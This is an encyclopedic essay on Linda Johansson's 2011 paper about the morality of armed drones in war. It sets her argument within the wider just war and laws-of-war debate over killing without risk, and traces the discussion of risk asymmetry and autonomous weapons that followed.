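# Linda Johansson on the morality of using drones in war

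## Armed drones and the moral debate up to 2011

In 2011, Linda Johansson, a Swedish philosopher then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published "Is it Morally Right to Use Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in War?" in *Philosophy & Technology*. An unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone, is an aircraft with no one on board, and she wrote about armed drones controlled remotely by a crew. She argued that drones may determine which moral theory guides the interpretation of the laws of war, that they may make wars easier to start, and that states should therefore revise or supplement those laws. By then, philosophers and lawyers had been arguing for about a decade over killing without risk to oneself. Some thought it undermined a soldier's right to kill, while others thought commanders in a just war had a duty to keep their own people out of danger.

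### The aircraft and their use

Most of what philosophers wrote about drones in those years concerned two American aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. Both are slow propeller planes that carry cameras and laser-guided missiles and can circle over one place for many hours. The Reaper also carries bombs. A crew near the airfield launches the plane, and then a pilot and a sensor operator, who may be on another continent, take over by satellite link. UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* reported in 2012 that most American drone pilots worked in Nevada and could go home from a shift over a war zone to a parents' meeting at school. In a missile attack, the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target, the pilot fires, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. Both crew members see the result on their screens.

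Cruise missiles and long-range artillery kept their crews out of the enemy's reach long before armed drones did. The newer feature of drones, according to the philosopher Jeff McMahan's foreword to *Killing by Remote Control* (2012), was that operators could watch an area at length before deciding whether, when and where to strike. These drones are neither fast nor hard to shoot down, so they suit wars against enemies who have no air force.

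The United States first fired missiles from Predators in Afghanistan in 2001. Over the next ten years its armed forces flew drones over Afghanistan and Iraq and, in 2011, Libya, while the CIA, a civilian intelligence agency, used them to kill suspected militants in Pakistan and Yemen. Most flights ended without a shot. *Keeping Up with the Drones*, an American military paper on whether just war theory is obsolete, cites Air Force figures for Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008: Predators and Reapers attacked targets on 244 of 10,949 missions, about 2.2%. But the programme was growing quickly. In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, reported 48% more drone patrols in combat zones than a year before. The philosopher Brian Orend, writing for E-International Relations in 2013, gave estimates for the period since 2000: attacks had gone from none to more than 300, and spending from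 $284 million to over $3.3 billion. (His count of attacks probably leaves out Iraq and Afghanistan, given the 244 missions there in two years alone.)

The strikes in Pakistan and Yemen gave drones much of their public reputation, but their justification may depend on the target. McMahan points out that one might defend killing Taliban fighters in their refuges as an act of war against enemy combatants, but killing members of al-Qaeda in the same hills only as police action against criminals whom no one can arrest. An objection to targeted killing is not in itself an objection to drones, which can also support infantry in an ordinary battle.

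### Just war theory and the laws of war

Just war theorists hold that war is sometimes permissible, and try to work out when a state may fight and how. Their subject has two main parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the resort to war. Its usual conditions include a just cause, such as defence against aggression, a decision by a legitimate authority, the exhaustion of peaceful means, and harm in reasonable proportion to the good the war can achieve. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during war. On the traditional view the two are independent, so a soldier who follows the rules of conduct does no wrong by fighting, even for an aggressor. The American philosopher Michael Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers, and much of the debate about drones depends on whether he is right.

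The laws of war bind governments, whereas moral theories do not. These laws consist of treaties such as the Hague and Geneva Conventions, in which states agree to limit how they fight, and customary rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Many of the rules came from just war theory, but they cover only conduct within a war, regardless of who started it. Other law, chiefly the United Nations Charter, governs the decision to use force. Orend observes that no treaty dealt with drones, but the general rules on attacks apply to any weapon. Orend therefore moves a little too quickly in concluding that the question of their use falls squarely to ethics.

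Two of those rules matter most for drones. Distinction requires soldiers to aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, traces this rule to Article 48 of the treaty and notes that the International Court of Justice called it an "intransgressible principle" of customary law in 1996. Proportionality in attack requires that the expected harm to civilians who are not targeted not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects.

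Suppose a Predator crew finds an enemy commander asleep in a farmhouse, with a family of five in the house next door. The commander is a lawful target, asleep or awake, but the principle of distinction forbids attacking the family, even if their deaths would frighten the whole district into surrender. A missile aimed at the commander may still kill them, so the officer in charge has to weigh five probable deaths against the military advantage of killing him, and must call off the strike if the deaths would be excessive. The rule provides no formula for this comparison, and Johansson would later look for the influence of moral theories in gaps of this kind.

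### Kahn: the right to kill depends on mutual risk

Killing that commander in his bed would be murder in peacetime. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, had an account of what makes such killing permissible in war. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), he argued that this account raised a problem for any army that fought without danger to itself, whether or not it used drones. Three years earlier, NATO had bombed Serbia over Kosovo with crewed aircraft, and the United States had lost no one in combat. According to Sebastian Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, this was the first American war without a U.S. combat death.

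As McMahan reconstructs it, Kahn's argument starts from the premise that soldiers do not choose their wars and cannot freely refuse to fight when ordered. Soldiers on both sides are therefore morally innocent, so guilt cannot explain why they are fair targets. Kahn appeals instead to a separate morality of the battlefield, based on a right of self-defence "within the conditions of mutual imposition of risk": each soldier may kill the other because each endangers the other. This right does not depend on the aims of the war, although a soldier who defends himself and his comrades also advances his government's purposes. If the soldiers on one side face no danger, they have nobody to defend themselves against. Their enemies are still innocent, so killing them is no longer permitted, however good the cause.

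Kahn later restated this idea, writing that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill" (reproduced in Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects*, 2015).

Kahn thought a safe and powerful state could still use force, but that it must act as police do, under different rules of engagement and with different institutions to control the decision. Police, for example, may not shoot someone just for wearing a uniform. Kahn also accepted that a state could intervene in someone else's war, provided that both sides were already fighting and continued to fight.

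Hardly any war has been an even match, which raises an obvious doubt about Kahn's argument. Archers, gunners and bomber crews have all tried to kill from where the enemy could not reach them. Kaempf, who builds on Kahn's argument, accepts this and says that every army naturally seeks such an advantage. He argues that the morality of war requires only a rough symmetry over the war as a whole, not in each engagement. A sniper who shoots from safety in the morning may die under shellfire in the evening, whereas a drone crew in Nevada runs no such risk. Kaempf adds that mutual risk explains why soldiers may not kill civilians, since civilians are unarmed and nobody can plead self-defence against them. If he is right, an army that takes no risks also abandons the principle that separates lawful targets from everyone else.

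In a 1999 essay on Kosovo, Walzer had written something that sounds similar to Kahn's claim: "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." McMahan finds the passage obscure. He suggests that Walzer may have meant only that soldiers must not make themselves safer by shifting danger to civilians, as pilots might by bombing from too high to see whom they hit. On that reading, the passage is no objection to a drone that hits the right person. Kahn's claim is much stronger because it concerns the killing of enemy soldiers, and more accurate weapons would not answer it.

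### Strawser: a duty to use drones

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who had spent eight years on active duty in the US Air Force and taught at its academy, told UConn Today that he began "ethically suspicious of drones". He came to defend them, and in "Moral Predators", which the *Journal of Military Ethics* published in 2010, he argued that a state with a just cause ought to use drones in place of crewed aircraft if they do the job equally well.

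His argument rests on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Other things being equal, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Ordering them to take such a risk is permissible if it helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer means can match. A police chief who has a bomb-disposal robot would need a reason of that sort to send an officer in a padded suit instead, as would an air force that sends a pilot when a drone could do the job.

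Ryan Jenkins, in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets out an argument that using drones is sometimes obligatory. Its premises are that commanders must minimise the risk to their soldiers if they can do so without sacrificing some greater value, that drones usually lower that risk, and that they usually sacrifice no greater value. Jenkins thinks the first two are hard to deny. Some people worry about psychological harm to drone crews, but he replies that it is surely smaller than what soldiers in the field may suffer. He considers the third premise the controversial one. Many objections to drones are that they do sacrifice a greater value, such as civilian lives, restraint in going to war, or respect for the enemy.

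The duty applies only if the goal is good, so an aggressor has no such duty and cannot use the principle as an excuse. The means must also be just. The duty would lapse if drone crews were worse than pilots at telling fighters from civilians, or killed more bystanders for the same military gain. Strawser was uneasy about much of American practice, and questioned the CIA's killing of suspected militants on grounds of sovereignty and due process. His examples of a proper use were defending Poland against Germany in the Second World War and Kuwait against Iraq half a century later.

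The asymmetry objection to this view is that killing is wrong, or at least harder to justify, when one side bears almost no risk. Part of Strawser's answer is historical. Drones are "an extension of a long historical trajectory" in which armies have moved their fighters further from the enemy to protect them, and few people who accept artillery or cruise missiles can explain why the next step should be different. This argument has some force against people who merely find drones distasteful, but less against Kahn, who could reply that the trajectory has now passed the point where the justification for killing no longer holds.

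In the other, more fundamental strand, Strawser borrows from McMahan, who rejects the moral equality of soldiers. Galliott's *Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Asymmetry Objection* (2012), a critical reply, describes the borrowing. McMahan holds that people become liable to attack by being responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion pose no such threat and so keep their right to life, while the invaders lose theirs. There is then no reason to think the defenders owe the invaders a fair fight, any more than a police marksman owes a hostage-taker a chance to shoot back.

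Kahn could accept the case of the marksman, since he thinks only policing remains without mutual risk. But he would deny that a conscript in an enemy trench resembles a hostage-taker. He and Strawser disagree less about drones than about whether ordinary soldiers are responsible for the wars they fight in. If they are, the just side's safety is purely a benefit. Otherwise, Strawser needs another justification for letting a drone operator in Nevada kill them.

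### Sparrow: riskless killing and easier wars

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow stood between these positions. He counted at least 23 distinct ethical issues with robotic weapons, and said in a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, that riskless warfare was the most important. Footage of drone strikes looked to him like "shooting fish in a barrel". Soldiers could traditionally say that enemy combatants were legitimate targets because they were a threat. Armed members of the Taliban may want to kill Americans, but so may their unarmed supporters, and neither can reach the drone's crew. This raises the question of what makes the fighters legitimate targets for the crew.

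Sparrow was not sure that Kahn had the answer. Sleeping soldiers are legitimate targets in any war, although they are only a hypothetical threat because they might wake up and attack tomorrow. If a hypothetical threat is enough, Kahn's argument needs more than the notion of threat. Even so, Sparrow felt there was a difference between an enemy who is not currently attacking and one who wants to attack but has no means of doing so. In 2010 he was still trying to explain it. He thought policing was the right model for justifying the killing of people who pose no threat to the killer, and that police must take far more care than soldiers to protect bystanders. He did not expect armies to adopt that standard, and thought it more likely that they would use robots to kill people when they shouldn't.

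His view on the duty to use drones was close to Strawser's. He argued that if a robot can do a person's job without raising other ethical problems, it is wrong to send the person, and he thought remotely controlled weapons such as the Predator would often meet that test. He also gave little weight to the complaint that drones make it easier to kill from far away. He replied that crossbows did the same, and that a drone operator, who sees what happens to the target, may be more reluctant to fire than an artillery gunner. He did worry about how crews cope after an attack, because they see the bloody results without the informal support that soldiers abroad give one another. He had heard anecdotal reports of very high rates of post-traumatic stress among them.

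Sparrow's other main concern was that robots could make wars more likely to start. Governments struggle to keep public support for a war once their soldiers start dying, and he suspected that robots appealed to them largely for this reason. Leaders who expect no casualties on their own side may be more willing to attack. He believed that the Predator had already had this effect in Pakistan and northern Africa, though he didn't compare what the United States did there with what it would have done without the drone. He also feared accidents, for instance if great powers kept long-range armed drones on permanent patrol just outside one another's airspace.

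So it might be right to use a weapon that nobody should have built. Sparrow therefore proposed arms control for robotic weapons in "Predators or Plowshares?" (2009). Agreements would limit the weapons' range, how long they can stay on station, their capacity to act autonomously, and the number, yield and range of the munitions they carry. He thought rival states should begin with bilateral or regional deals, since the United States and Israel, which led the field, would accept limits only when competitors could threaten them in the same way.

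Sparrow is better known for "Killer Robots" (2007), which makes a separate argument about autonomous weapons, those that select and attack targets without a further human decision. He imagined machines so independent that it would seem unfair to hold their commanders responsible for the machines' choices, but that could not bear responsibility themselves, and he compared them to child soldiers. This argument does not apply to the Predator, which is remotely controlled. Sparrow said in the interview that the human being does the killing with such a drone and is responsible for it.

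### The special issue of 2011

On 3 November 2010 the blog Moral Machines posted a call for papers for a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology* on "Robotics: War and Peace". The guest editor was John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University in California. Submissions were due by 9 January 2011, with publication planned for July, and Sullins attributed the tight schedule to the pace of the technology. He invited papers on topics ranging from peacekeeping robots to robotic companions for the lonely, but several of his questions were directly relevant to drones. He asked whether drones made the world more or less stable, and how modern thinking on the rules of war needed to change now that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons were spreading so fast. He particularly wanted papers that suggested a way forward as well as criticising.

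Johansson's paper appeared in that issue. In his introduction, Sullins called military applications by far the most important part of robot ethics. He urged his colleagues to give more attention to remotely controlled machines, because nearly all the robots then in use were remotely controlled. He asked whether such weapons made it too easy to enter a conflict, and whether politicians would come to see them as an easy way to wage nearly continuous covert wars.

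## Johansson's argument in 2011 and how she extended it

In the abstract of *Is it Morally Right to Use Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in War?* (2011), Johansson argues that drones may, "more than any other weapon", determine which normative theory guides the interpretation of the laws of war. She also argues that drones reduce casualties for the side that has them, but may make war seem free of risk, rather like a computer game, and so lower the threshold for starting one. This second argument is close to Sullins's worry about easy, covert wars. Johansson concludes that it is important to revise the laws of war or add rules specifically for drones.

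A normative theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Utilitarians, for example, judge an act by its total consequences, while rights theorists hold that one may not do certain things to a person even to produce a better total. Such theories can affect how people read a law only if its text leaves room for interpretation. In the abstract of her doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War* (2013), in which the drone paper is the first of seven, Johansson suggests that the laws of war are "too wide" and that people might interpret them differently depending on the moral theory they use.

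It is less clear what drones add to this. They may only make the choice of theory matter more often, because a commander who can attack without losing anyone has to decide how many civilian deaths that safety justifies. Or they may change which theory people accept, because a state that owns drones has a motive to favour whichever theory permits their use, and other states may come to follow its lawyers' reading. The word "determine" suggests this second, causal claim, which would need evidence from military manuals, legal opinions or court decisions. When Johansson summarised the essay for her earlier thesis, *Robots and Moral Agency* (2011), she wrote more cautiously that drones "might affect" how people interpret the laws. In the 2013 summary she no longer ranked drones above other weapons. The weaker version is easier to defend, though the differences in wording between three short abstracts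 may not matter much.

In the 2011 abstract, Johansson draws a conclusion about what should happen to the law, without answering yes or no to the question in her title. She doesn't name the theories she has in mind or raise the asymmetry objection. Risk matters in her summary because it affects decisions to go to war. She took up the justification for killing later, when she wrote about robots.

### A strike or a raid

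The following illustration is not Johansson's own. An army wants to destroy a militia's weapons store in a village. If it fires a missile from a drone, it expects three civilians and none of its own soldiers to die. If it sends infantry at night, it expects one civilian and four of its soldiers to die. The army has a just cause, and either attack would destroy the store and kill the same number of militiamen.

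Someone who wants to minimise total deaths will choose the strike, in which three people die, over the raid, in which five die. But the raid kills one civilian instead of three, so someone who thinks soldiers have a duty to accept risk to spare civilians will choose the raid.

The disagreement can be expressed as one about how much a soldier's death counts. Let a civilian's death count as 1 and a soldier's as *w*. The strike's weighted death toll is 3 and the raid's is 1 + 4*w*, so the raid is better whenever *w* is less than one half. A person who counts all lives equally sets *w* at 1. A person who thinks that soldiers, unlike civilians, have taken on danger as part of their role may set it much lower, though probably not at zero, since hardly anyone would send a hundred soldiers to their deaths to spare two civilians.

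Knowing which family of theories a commander accepts may not be enough to predict the choice. One rights theorist might say that the two additional civilians have a right not to die for the soldiers' safety, while another might say that the four soldiers have a right not to have their commander sacrifice their lives when a safer weapon is available. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk doesn't settle the choice either. It permits a commander to order a risk when no safer means would achieve the good aim as well, so someone must first decide whether sparing the two civilians is part of that aim.

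A utilitarian might also look beyond the single attack. Suppose the army would carry out the raid only once, but would order two such drone strikes because they spare its own soldiers' lives. The two strikes kill six civilians, while the raid kills five people in total. Unless the second strike prevents at least one death elsewhere, the raid now results in fewer deaths. This connects Johansson's two worries, because a utilitarian interpreting the law has to include the effect of drones on the readiness to attack among the consequences.

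The law leaves the commander some choice. Under the rule of proportionality in attack, the commander might reasonably find that neither three deaths nor one would be excessive. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian deaths. The raid would kill fewer civilians, but Article 57 sets no figure for deciding whether losing four soldiers is "feasible" when a safe alternative exists. A moral theory can guide the choice here in the way Johansson describes.

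The example also shows why it matters whose casualties drones reduce. Johansson says they reduce casualties for the side that has them. Koch (2014), writing on the ethics of combat drones, says that military robots create the impression of a "risk minimization war", and contrasts this with the British sociologist Martin Shaw's warning about "risk transfer wars". The strike in the example fits both descriptions, because it saves four soldiers and two more civilians die.

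### Whether the vagueness is peculiar to drones

The same dilemma could arise with a crewed bomber flying too high for the enemy to hit, or with long-range artillery. Lawyers have trouble with proportionality whatever the weapon. *The principle of proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, a study from Lund University, starts from the premise that the rule is difficult to apply, and suggests that one can question whether anyone applies it in practice at all. The University of Oslo's outline of another thesis on the subject describes a commander in the field who judges what is excessive within a "military margin of appreciation". The judgement has to be reasonable, and a court may later review it. The margin is the same for a mortar and a Reaper drone.

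So Johansson's premise about the law looks right, but it doesn't show that drones matter more than other weapons. Brookman Byrne's legal analysis of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia gives her some further support. Brookman Byrne concludes that drones can comply with the laws of war, though this often depends on which interpretation of the law is in force. This doesn't show that moral theories cause the differences in interpretation. Lawyers can disagree about a treaty for other reasons, such as weighing state practice differently or disagreeing about whether an armed conflict exists.

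A critic of drones provides a better example of a weapon influencing an interpretation, although it concerns just war theory and not the law. In *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, Hall argues that asymmetric drone warfare is immoral, using new interpretations of proportionality and of the moral equality of combatants. Hall's stated reason for the new interpretations is that drone warfare has survived the arguments based on the traditional ones. Hall therefore starts from the practice and looks for a reading of the principles that condemns it, just as a government could look for one that permits it. Either would be an example of what Johansson describes, and either gives some reason to doubt that the principles settle the matter by themselves.

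Drones may also make existing law stricter. The main argument of *Lifting the fog of war*, published by the Danish research institute DIIS, is that "seeing and knowing triggers obligations". A gunner who shells a village may not know who is in it. A drone crew that has watched it for two days has a much weaker excuse, so the ordinary duty to take precautions demands more of the crew, without any new rule. This is a problem for Johansson if she means that drones make the law constrain commanders less, but it is less of a problem if she means that they bring out moral disagreement. A commander who knows that there are three civilians in the building can no longer put the decision down to uncertainty about the facts, and has to decide how much their lives weigh against those of the soldiers.

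That knowledge is often much poorer than the illustration assumes. In 2014, KTH interviewed Johansson for *Future of robot warfare poses ethical questions*, which cited an estimate that drones had killed between 2,200 and 3,300 people in Pakistan since 2004, 400 of them civilians. It also cited the Pakistani defence ministry's count of 67 civilian deaths since 2008. The different periods probably explain only part of this sixfold gap. When counts of past civilian deaths differ this much, a commander's forecast of three deaths from one option and one from the other deserves some suspicion. Better cameras help to find the people in a building, but they don't settle who counts as a civilian.

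### Rules of conduct and the start of wars

Johansson's worry about starting wars faces a different difficulty, because the laws of war don't cover the decision to start one. If drones make governments too ready to attack, the obvious remedy is to change the law on resorting to force, or the domestic rules on who may authorise it. Changing the rules on how drone crews choose targets might leave a government just as eager to send drones. The laws of war also apply equally to both sides, so a new restriction would bind even a country defending itself against invasion.

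In *The legal and ethical implications of drone warfare*, Boyle thinks the American programme was new less because of its technology than because the Obama administration claimed a presumptive right of anticipatory self-defence, which allowed it to strike wherever al-Qaeda and its allies were present. He fears that other states will adopt the practice and that the barriers to using force will fall. If he is right, a treaty on drones would not address the main problem, since a government could use the same doctrine to justify a commando raid.

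The inference still has some support, however, because some restrictions on weapons also affect when governments can fight, as Sparrow's proposed limits on range would. Sharief (2020), who thinks using drones exploits weaknesses in the law and makes states more willing to carry out small armed operations, would confine military drones to legally recognised armed conflicts. This rule about drones works by restricting when states can use them.

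A rule of conduct could also indirectly make war less tempting. If the law required the army in the illustration to choose the raid, civilians would be spared, but four soldiers would probably die in each such attack, and the government would have to explain their deaths to voters. It would be hard to tell those soldiers that they had to face death partly to keep their government cautious. Strawser would have good reason to call that an unnecessary risk, at least if the war was just and the government needed no such restraint. Johansson's call for revised or additional rules is broad enough to cover any of these measures, and she does not choose among them in her abstract.

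Johansson's argument about the threshold only requires that war seem free of risk to those who decide whether to start one, and perhaps to their voters, so her comparison with a computer game does not have to hold for drone crews. She told KTH herself that post-traumatic stress may be just as severe in an operator as in a regular soldier. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* also rejects the claim that distant operators are as morally disengaged as people playing violent video games, and explores why some might suffer moral injury, a lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe wrong. Such suffering would restrain those who decide on war only if they knew and cared about it. It would, though, qualify the benefit that Johansson grants to drones, since a count of the dead leaves out this harm to the side that owns them.

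The interview also covered "secret war", fought with little transparency and few troops, which robots and especially drones can make easier. This is a separate problem from a war seeming too safe. Voters may tolerate a war they know about because none of their own soldiers are dying in it, but they can't object to one they have never heard of. Publishing the strikes and their casualties would address the secrecy but wouldn't change how little risk the war poses to the country waging it.

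### Crews beyond the battlefield

Johansson reversed the usual point of view in a question she put to KTH. She asked whether someone on the other side of the earth may attack the operators who control the drones, since soldiers may kill enemy soldiers in war.

The law is fairly clear on military crews. They are combatants, and in an armed conflict the enemy may attack them in Nevada as well as in Afghanistan, within the ordinary limits of distinction and proportionality. An operator who has finished a shift and is on the way to a parents' meeting is still a lawful target, although bombing the school would almost certainly be unlawful because of the other people there. CIA crews are civilians, and the enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

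A state that claims that its drone crews have a soldier's right to kill must therefore accept that their home towns may contain lawful targets. This gives both sides the same legal permission, which partly answers the complaint that drone warfare is one-sided. It wouldn't satisfy Kahn, because a militiaman who may lawfully attack targets in Nevada but cannot get there puts nobody there at risk.

Johansson was also uneasy about operators who track a person from safety for days, perhaps a week, before killing him. She said this differs from the situation of ordinary soldiers, who face their opponents directly. A sniper may also lie in wait, so it is hard to say that watching alone makes the killing wrong. Long surveillance should even help a crew to tell a fighter from a civilian. But over a week the crew will also see the target eat, sleep and talk to his family, when he is no danger to them.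 The longer they watch, the less the killing resembles self-defence. They may also come to know the person they are about to kill better, which may be part of what she meant when she spoke of trauma.

### From remote control to robot soldiers

Johansson's later work also concerns weapons without a human operator. In the interview, she described how an air force might arrive at them without deciding to. To save money, it might give an operator two drones to control instead of one. Because people tend to rely on technology and some decisions have to be very quick, "man becomes the weakest link," as she put it, and the operator can easily step out of the decision loop and leave control to the computer.

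This is a prediction about incentives, and various rules could keep it from coming true, such as limiting each operator to one armed drone or requiring a person to approve every shot. The second rule might achieve little if operators approved whatever the computer recommended. So formally involving a person does not guarantee that anyone has made a decision, even when the aircraft's owner still describes it as remotely controlled.

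In the second paper in *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, Johansson suggests that the justification for killing in war is "substantially undermined" if robots replace human beings to a large extent. Her interview with KTH indicates one line of reasoning. A soldier in danger of being killed may kill in self-defence, but a robot has no life to lose. One could argue that it therefore has no right to defend itself, and she asked whether this meant that robots had lost the right to kill human soldiers.

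An obvious reply is that people may also kill in defence of others. A robot that shoots a gunman to protect the infantry beside it doesn't need a right to protect itself. This may explain why it matters how far robots replace soldiers. In a platoon with one robot and twenty soldiers, the robot can defend its comrades. In a force of only robots, it has nobody at the front to defend, so its owner would have to justify the killing as defence of people further away, such as civilians whom the enemy will attack unless someone stops him. An army repelling an invasion can often do this, but an army that sends robots to fight people who can't reach its country will find it much harder.

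If this reasoning works, it should also apply to some uses of ordinary drones. A Predator supporting infantry under fire helps to defend them, but one flying over a region where its owner has no troops is in much the same position as the robot force. Remote control already removes the danger to the attacker, though removing the last human decision-maker raises further problems of responsibility. Johansson's conclusion about future robots is therefore close to Kahn's objection to riskless war, and it is open to the same reply from McMahan and Strawser, that what matters is the enemy's responsibility for an unjust threat.

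Her work on responsibility doesn't remove this problem, because a robot could be accountable for a killing without ever having been in danger from the person it killed. In *Robots and Moral Agency* she had suggested that a robot should count as a moral agent if it can pass a moral version of the Turing test, in which a machine must behave well enough to pass for a human. She kept this view in the dissertation, and argued in another of its papers that a robot's agency depends on autonomy with respect to norms. The Predator would fail such a test, so people remain responsible for its attacks. A future robot might pass, and people could then perhaps hold it accountable for an unlawful killing, which would partly meet Sparrow's worry about machines whose actions nobody can fairly answer for.

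## Killing without risk: the debate since 2011

Johansson's paper seems to have drawn little extended discussion, and later writers cited other work for points she had also made. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) mention the worry that weapons like drones give their owners so much power that war becomes too likely. They call this the "threshold objection" and refer readers to an article by Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, also published in 2011, but they do not cite Johansson. In *Drones Risk and Moral Injury*, Christian Enemark gives six examples of earlier work on the justice of drone strikes, none of them hers. Her more distinctive claim, that drones may determine which moral theory guides the reading of the law, seems to have found even fewer followers.

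The press noticed Johansson in 2014 for her dissertation, not her drone paper. *Ethics of drone warfare* (2014), on the Australian trade site Electronics Online, reused the text of KTH's article about the dissertation. Two works that don't cite the drone paper are a small sample, and people may have read or taught it without citing it. Still, there is no good reason to credit it with the later arguments about risk. According to Simpson and Müller, philosophers writing about drones and risk had mostly asked whether justice requires both sides to be in danger, a question Johansson doesn't address in her abstract.

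### Galliott: from war to policing

The Australian philosopher Jai Galliott took up that question in his 2012 reply to Strawser, *Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Asymmetry Objection*. He argues that the moral equality of soldiers is harder to overturn than Strawser assumes, so Strawser dismisses the asymmetry too quickly. Galliott also argues that if the asymmetry reaches a certain level, it may remove the justification for going to war at all and leave some sort of policing as the only option.

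Galliott's conclusion sounds like Kahn's, but it is about the resort to war, whereas Kahn asks what gives a soldier the right to kill. The condition of last resort could support Galliott's conclusion, because a state will struggle to show that only war can protect it from a militia that cannot reach its territory, citizens or troops. Whether the rules of war or policing apply would matter a great deal to the family living next to the sleeping commander in the earlier example, because police must take more care than soldiers to spare bystanders.

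The objection holds only if the stronger side's safety shows that the danger is too small to justify war, and often it doesn't. A distant state with drones may be safe while the militia massacres villagers across the border, and the danger to the villagers can be a just cause for war. Strawser's original argument already contains most of this answer. In his view, the invaders of Kuwait were liable to attack because of what they were doing to Kuwait, however safe the pilots defending it were. If the militia poses little threat to anyone, Strawser could agree with Galliott, because the duty to use drones applies only in a just war.

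Galliott also needs to say where the critical level lies. A casualty ratio would be a poor measure, since good training or a competent general can make a war lopsided without changing the cause it is fought for. Whatever the measure, his objection applies only to one-sided use, so it gives two well-armed states no reason to keep drones out of a war between them.

### Two critics in Strawser's own volume

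*Killing by Remote Control*, which Strawser edited, includes chapters by two critics who start from quite different positions. One is Uwe Steinhoff, who wrote "Killing Them Safely". He does not side with Kahn, and Simpson and Müller count his earlier work among the convincing replies to the view that combatants may kill only while they endanger each other. But Henriksen and Ringsmose, two Danish scholars of law and political science, recommend his chapter as a perceptive criticism of Strawser.

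As Simpson and Müller summarise the chapter, Steinhoff argues that extreme asymmetries of risk justify terrorism. This turns the usual objection into a question about what the weaker side may do in return. Henriksen and Ringsmose quote an argument by Suzy Killmister that shows how one might reach such a conclusion. A state attacked with remote weapons has no enemy soldiers to fight on the battlefield, so it can surrender, attack civilians, or attack what she calls "civilian combatants" inside the aggressor's country. If the attack is unjust, surrender may be too much to ask, and the people behind the weapons may be out of reach.

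A defence of terrorism along these lines would need two further premises: that the weaker side has no lawful target it can hit, and that such an emergency overrides the immunity of civilians. Most just war theorists would reject the second outright. The first is also doubtful in practice. Henriksen and Ringsmose point out that armed drones have a limited range and need bases near the area of operations, and that a working drone programme depends on local agents and spotters. The crews are lawful targets too, a point raised by Johansson's question about attacking operators. So the argument would at most excuse terrorism against an unjust attacker who was almost completely out of reach. It doesn't show that a defender does wrong by using drones, even when the aggressor has none.

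Sparrow's chapter, "War without Virtue?", is about the character of soldiers. Many writers on military ethics describe a warrior code, under which a good soldier cultivates virtues such as courage, loyalty and mercy. Sparrow argues that drones call the relevance of these virtues into question by turning combat into desk work, which requires neither physical strength nor valour.

A soldier who lacks courage can still fight for a just cause, so killing without courage is not necessarily wrong. The more plausible worry is that an army that no longer needs brave people might lose some restraint, because armies have used honour and courage to teach soldiers what they must not do as well as what they must. Drone operators still need moral courage, however, for example to refuse an unlawful order. The worry would count against drones only if the martial virtues depend on one another, so that mercy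 or loyalty weakens without danger, and if armies cannot teach them in other ways. Testing these claims about behaviour would require studying drone units over many years.

In *Killing from a Safe Distance*, Olsthoorn (2022) answers this kind of worry by arguing that restraint in using violence defines soldiers more than accepting risk does, so justice and temperance matter more than physical courage. He recalls that Walzer wanted soldiers to accept some danger to spare civilians, partly as a sign that they were serious about sparing them. A drone crew can't give that sign, but a drone can fly lower and more slowly than a crewed aircraft, which may help its crew tell fighters from civilians. Sending a pilot instead, merely to prove the air force's courage, could then put both the pilot and civilians in greater danger. I think Olsthoorn has the stronger argument about a single attack, but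 it doesn't settle Sparrow's worry about the institution.

### Unequal risk and unfair risk

Some people who dislike riskless killing may simply think it unfair for one side to carry all the danger. Simpson and Müller distinguish how much risk people face from how evenly a policy distributes it. In a population of 20 million, suppose one policy removes a risk for half the people and reduces it to one in a million for the others, while a second gives everybody a risk of one in two million. Both result in ten expected deaths, but the second is fairer. If the second isn't available, though, it would be perverse to refuse the first, because that would leave everyone in greater danger.

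They apply this mainly to autonomous weapons, but say that remotely piloted ones can redistribute risk in the same way. The attacker's soldiers are like the people whose risk disappears, and civilians on the other side are like those whose risk only falls. They consider the inequality acceptable only if the weapon makes those civilians safer than an ordinary army would, and as safe as the technology allows. The drone strike on the weapons store in the earlier example fails this test because it kills three civilians and the raid kills only one, and a commander could not justify the difference by the four soldiers the strike saves.

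This is a better reply to the complaint about fairness than to Kahn. A policy that lowers everyone's risk could still involve killing people who, in Kahn's view, nobody had a right to kill. Simpson and Müller don't try to settle that dispute and refer readers to Strawser and Steinhoff.

### Renic: earlier weapons that seemed unfair

Defenders of drones often argue that people came to accept other weapons they once thought unfair, and will probably accept drones as well. Neil Renic examines this argument in *UAVs and the End of Heroism* (2019). He finds that soldiers have long treated exposure to personal, physical risk as a crucial part of legitimate violence, so discomfort with drones is not just nostalgia. But he also describes a warrior ethos that evolves and increasingly takes account of restraint and professionalism. This helps to explain how soldiers could come to respect the users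 of a weapon that an earlier generation despised.

An ethos that has adapted before may adapt again, but getting used to a practice doesn't show that it was right. Simpson and Müller, discussing robots, argue that familiarity can change what counts as disrespectful, and that hardly anyone now thinks artillery is an insult to the enemy. That seems true of disrespect, which depends partly on convention, but it is much less plausible that familiarity could make someone liable to be killed if they weren't already.

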